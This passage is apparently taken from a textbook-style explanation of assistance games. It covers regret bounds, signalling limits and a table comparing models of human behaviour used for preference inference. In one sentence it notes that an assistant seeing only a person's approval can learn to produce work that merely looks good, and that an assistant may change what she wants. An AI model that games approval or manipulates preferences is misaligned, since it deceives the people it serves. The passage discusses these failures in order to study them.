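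The proof bounds the pair's regret over T rounds,

regret = (1 − 1/e) · (reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (reward actually earned).

Regret, the total shortfall over T rounds, grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so halving the bound on the average shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets her signal a new policy, the bound on regret falls to about √T, and halving the bound on the average takes about four times as many rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction than 1 − 1/e, unless a standard assumption in complexity theory is false.

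Even the best fixed pair may not serve her well. Suppose she wants one of three equally common dishes but has only two signals, and the reward is 1 for the right dish. The best pair succeeds two-thirds of the time, so the guarantee is only about 42 per cent in the long run, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing.

The guarantee requires the sequence of the human's preferences to be fixed before the game starts, so it doesn't cover an assistant that changes what she wants. It also requires the observed reward to be the real one. If the assistant sees only her approval, it can learn to produce work that looks good to her, as in the examples with hidden error messages.

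### The specifications compared

Some of these methods work well together. A designer could train a human model on recordings, allow for repeated mistakes and still check whether any goal fits. For the snack robot, though, the evidence favors fruit only if the human model includes the shelf. The table also includes three approaches from earlier sections.

| Specification | Assumption about the person | Failure avoided | Failure remaining |
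|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit bias terms | Her biases are on the designer's list | The robot mistakes a known bias for a preference | A bias missing from the list still looks like a goal or noise |
| Model of a learner | She improves with experience in roughly the assumed way | The robot treats early attempts as expert choices | Habits that practice doesn't remove |
| Boltzmann policy distribution | She picks a policy and sticks to it | One repeated mistake makes the robot ever more certain | One bias that affects many separate choices |
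| Situational confidence | Her behaviour fits the right goal well, if it is on the list | The robot learns from an action that none of its goals explains | A proxy that fits; real corrections that the robot ignores |
| Check on the first order | Her first order makes sense given what she cares about | The robot overrules her because a feature is missing | A missing feature whose effects another feature can explain |
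| Model learned from recordings | She acts like the recorded people, whose goals were known | Unrealistic assumptions about rationality | New people, new situations and goals that nobody can record |
| Learning from observed reward | She follows a particular learning algorithm | The robot depends on inferring the goal from her actions | Rewards that the assistant can't see; preferences that it changes |
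| Pragmatic reading | She chooses actions partly to inform the robot | The robot misses what she is trying to signal | The robot reads a message into ordinary behaviour |
| LESS | Similar options share their probability | The number of near-identical options distorts the inference | Biases unrelated to how similar the options are |
| Belief-based model | She acts on beliefs that the robot can model | The robot mistakes ignorance for a preference | Goals that her beliefs leave ambiguous |
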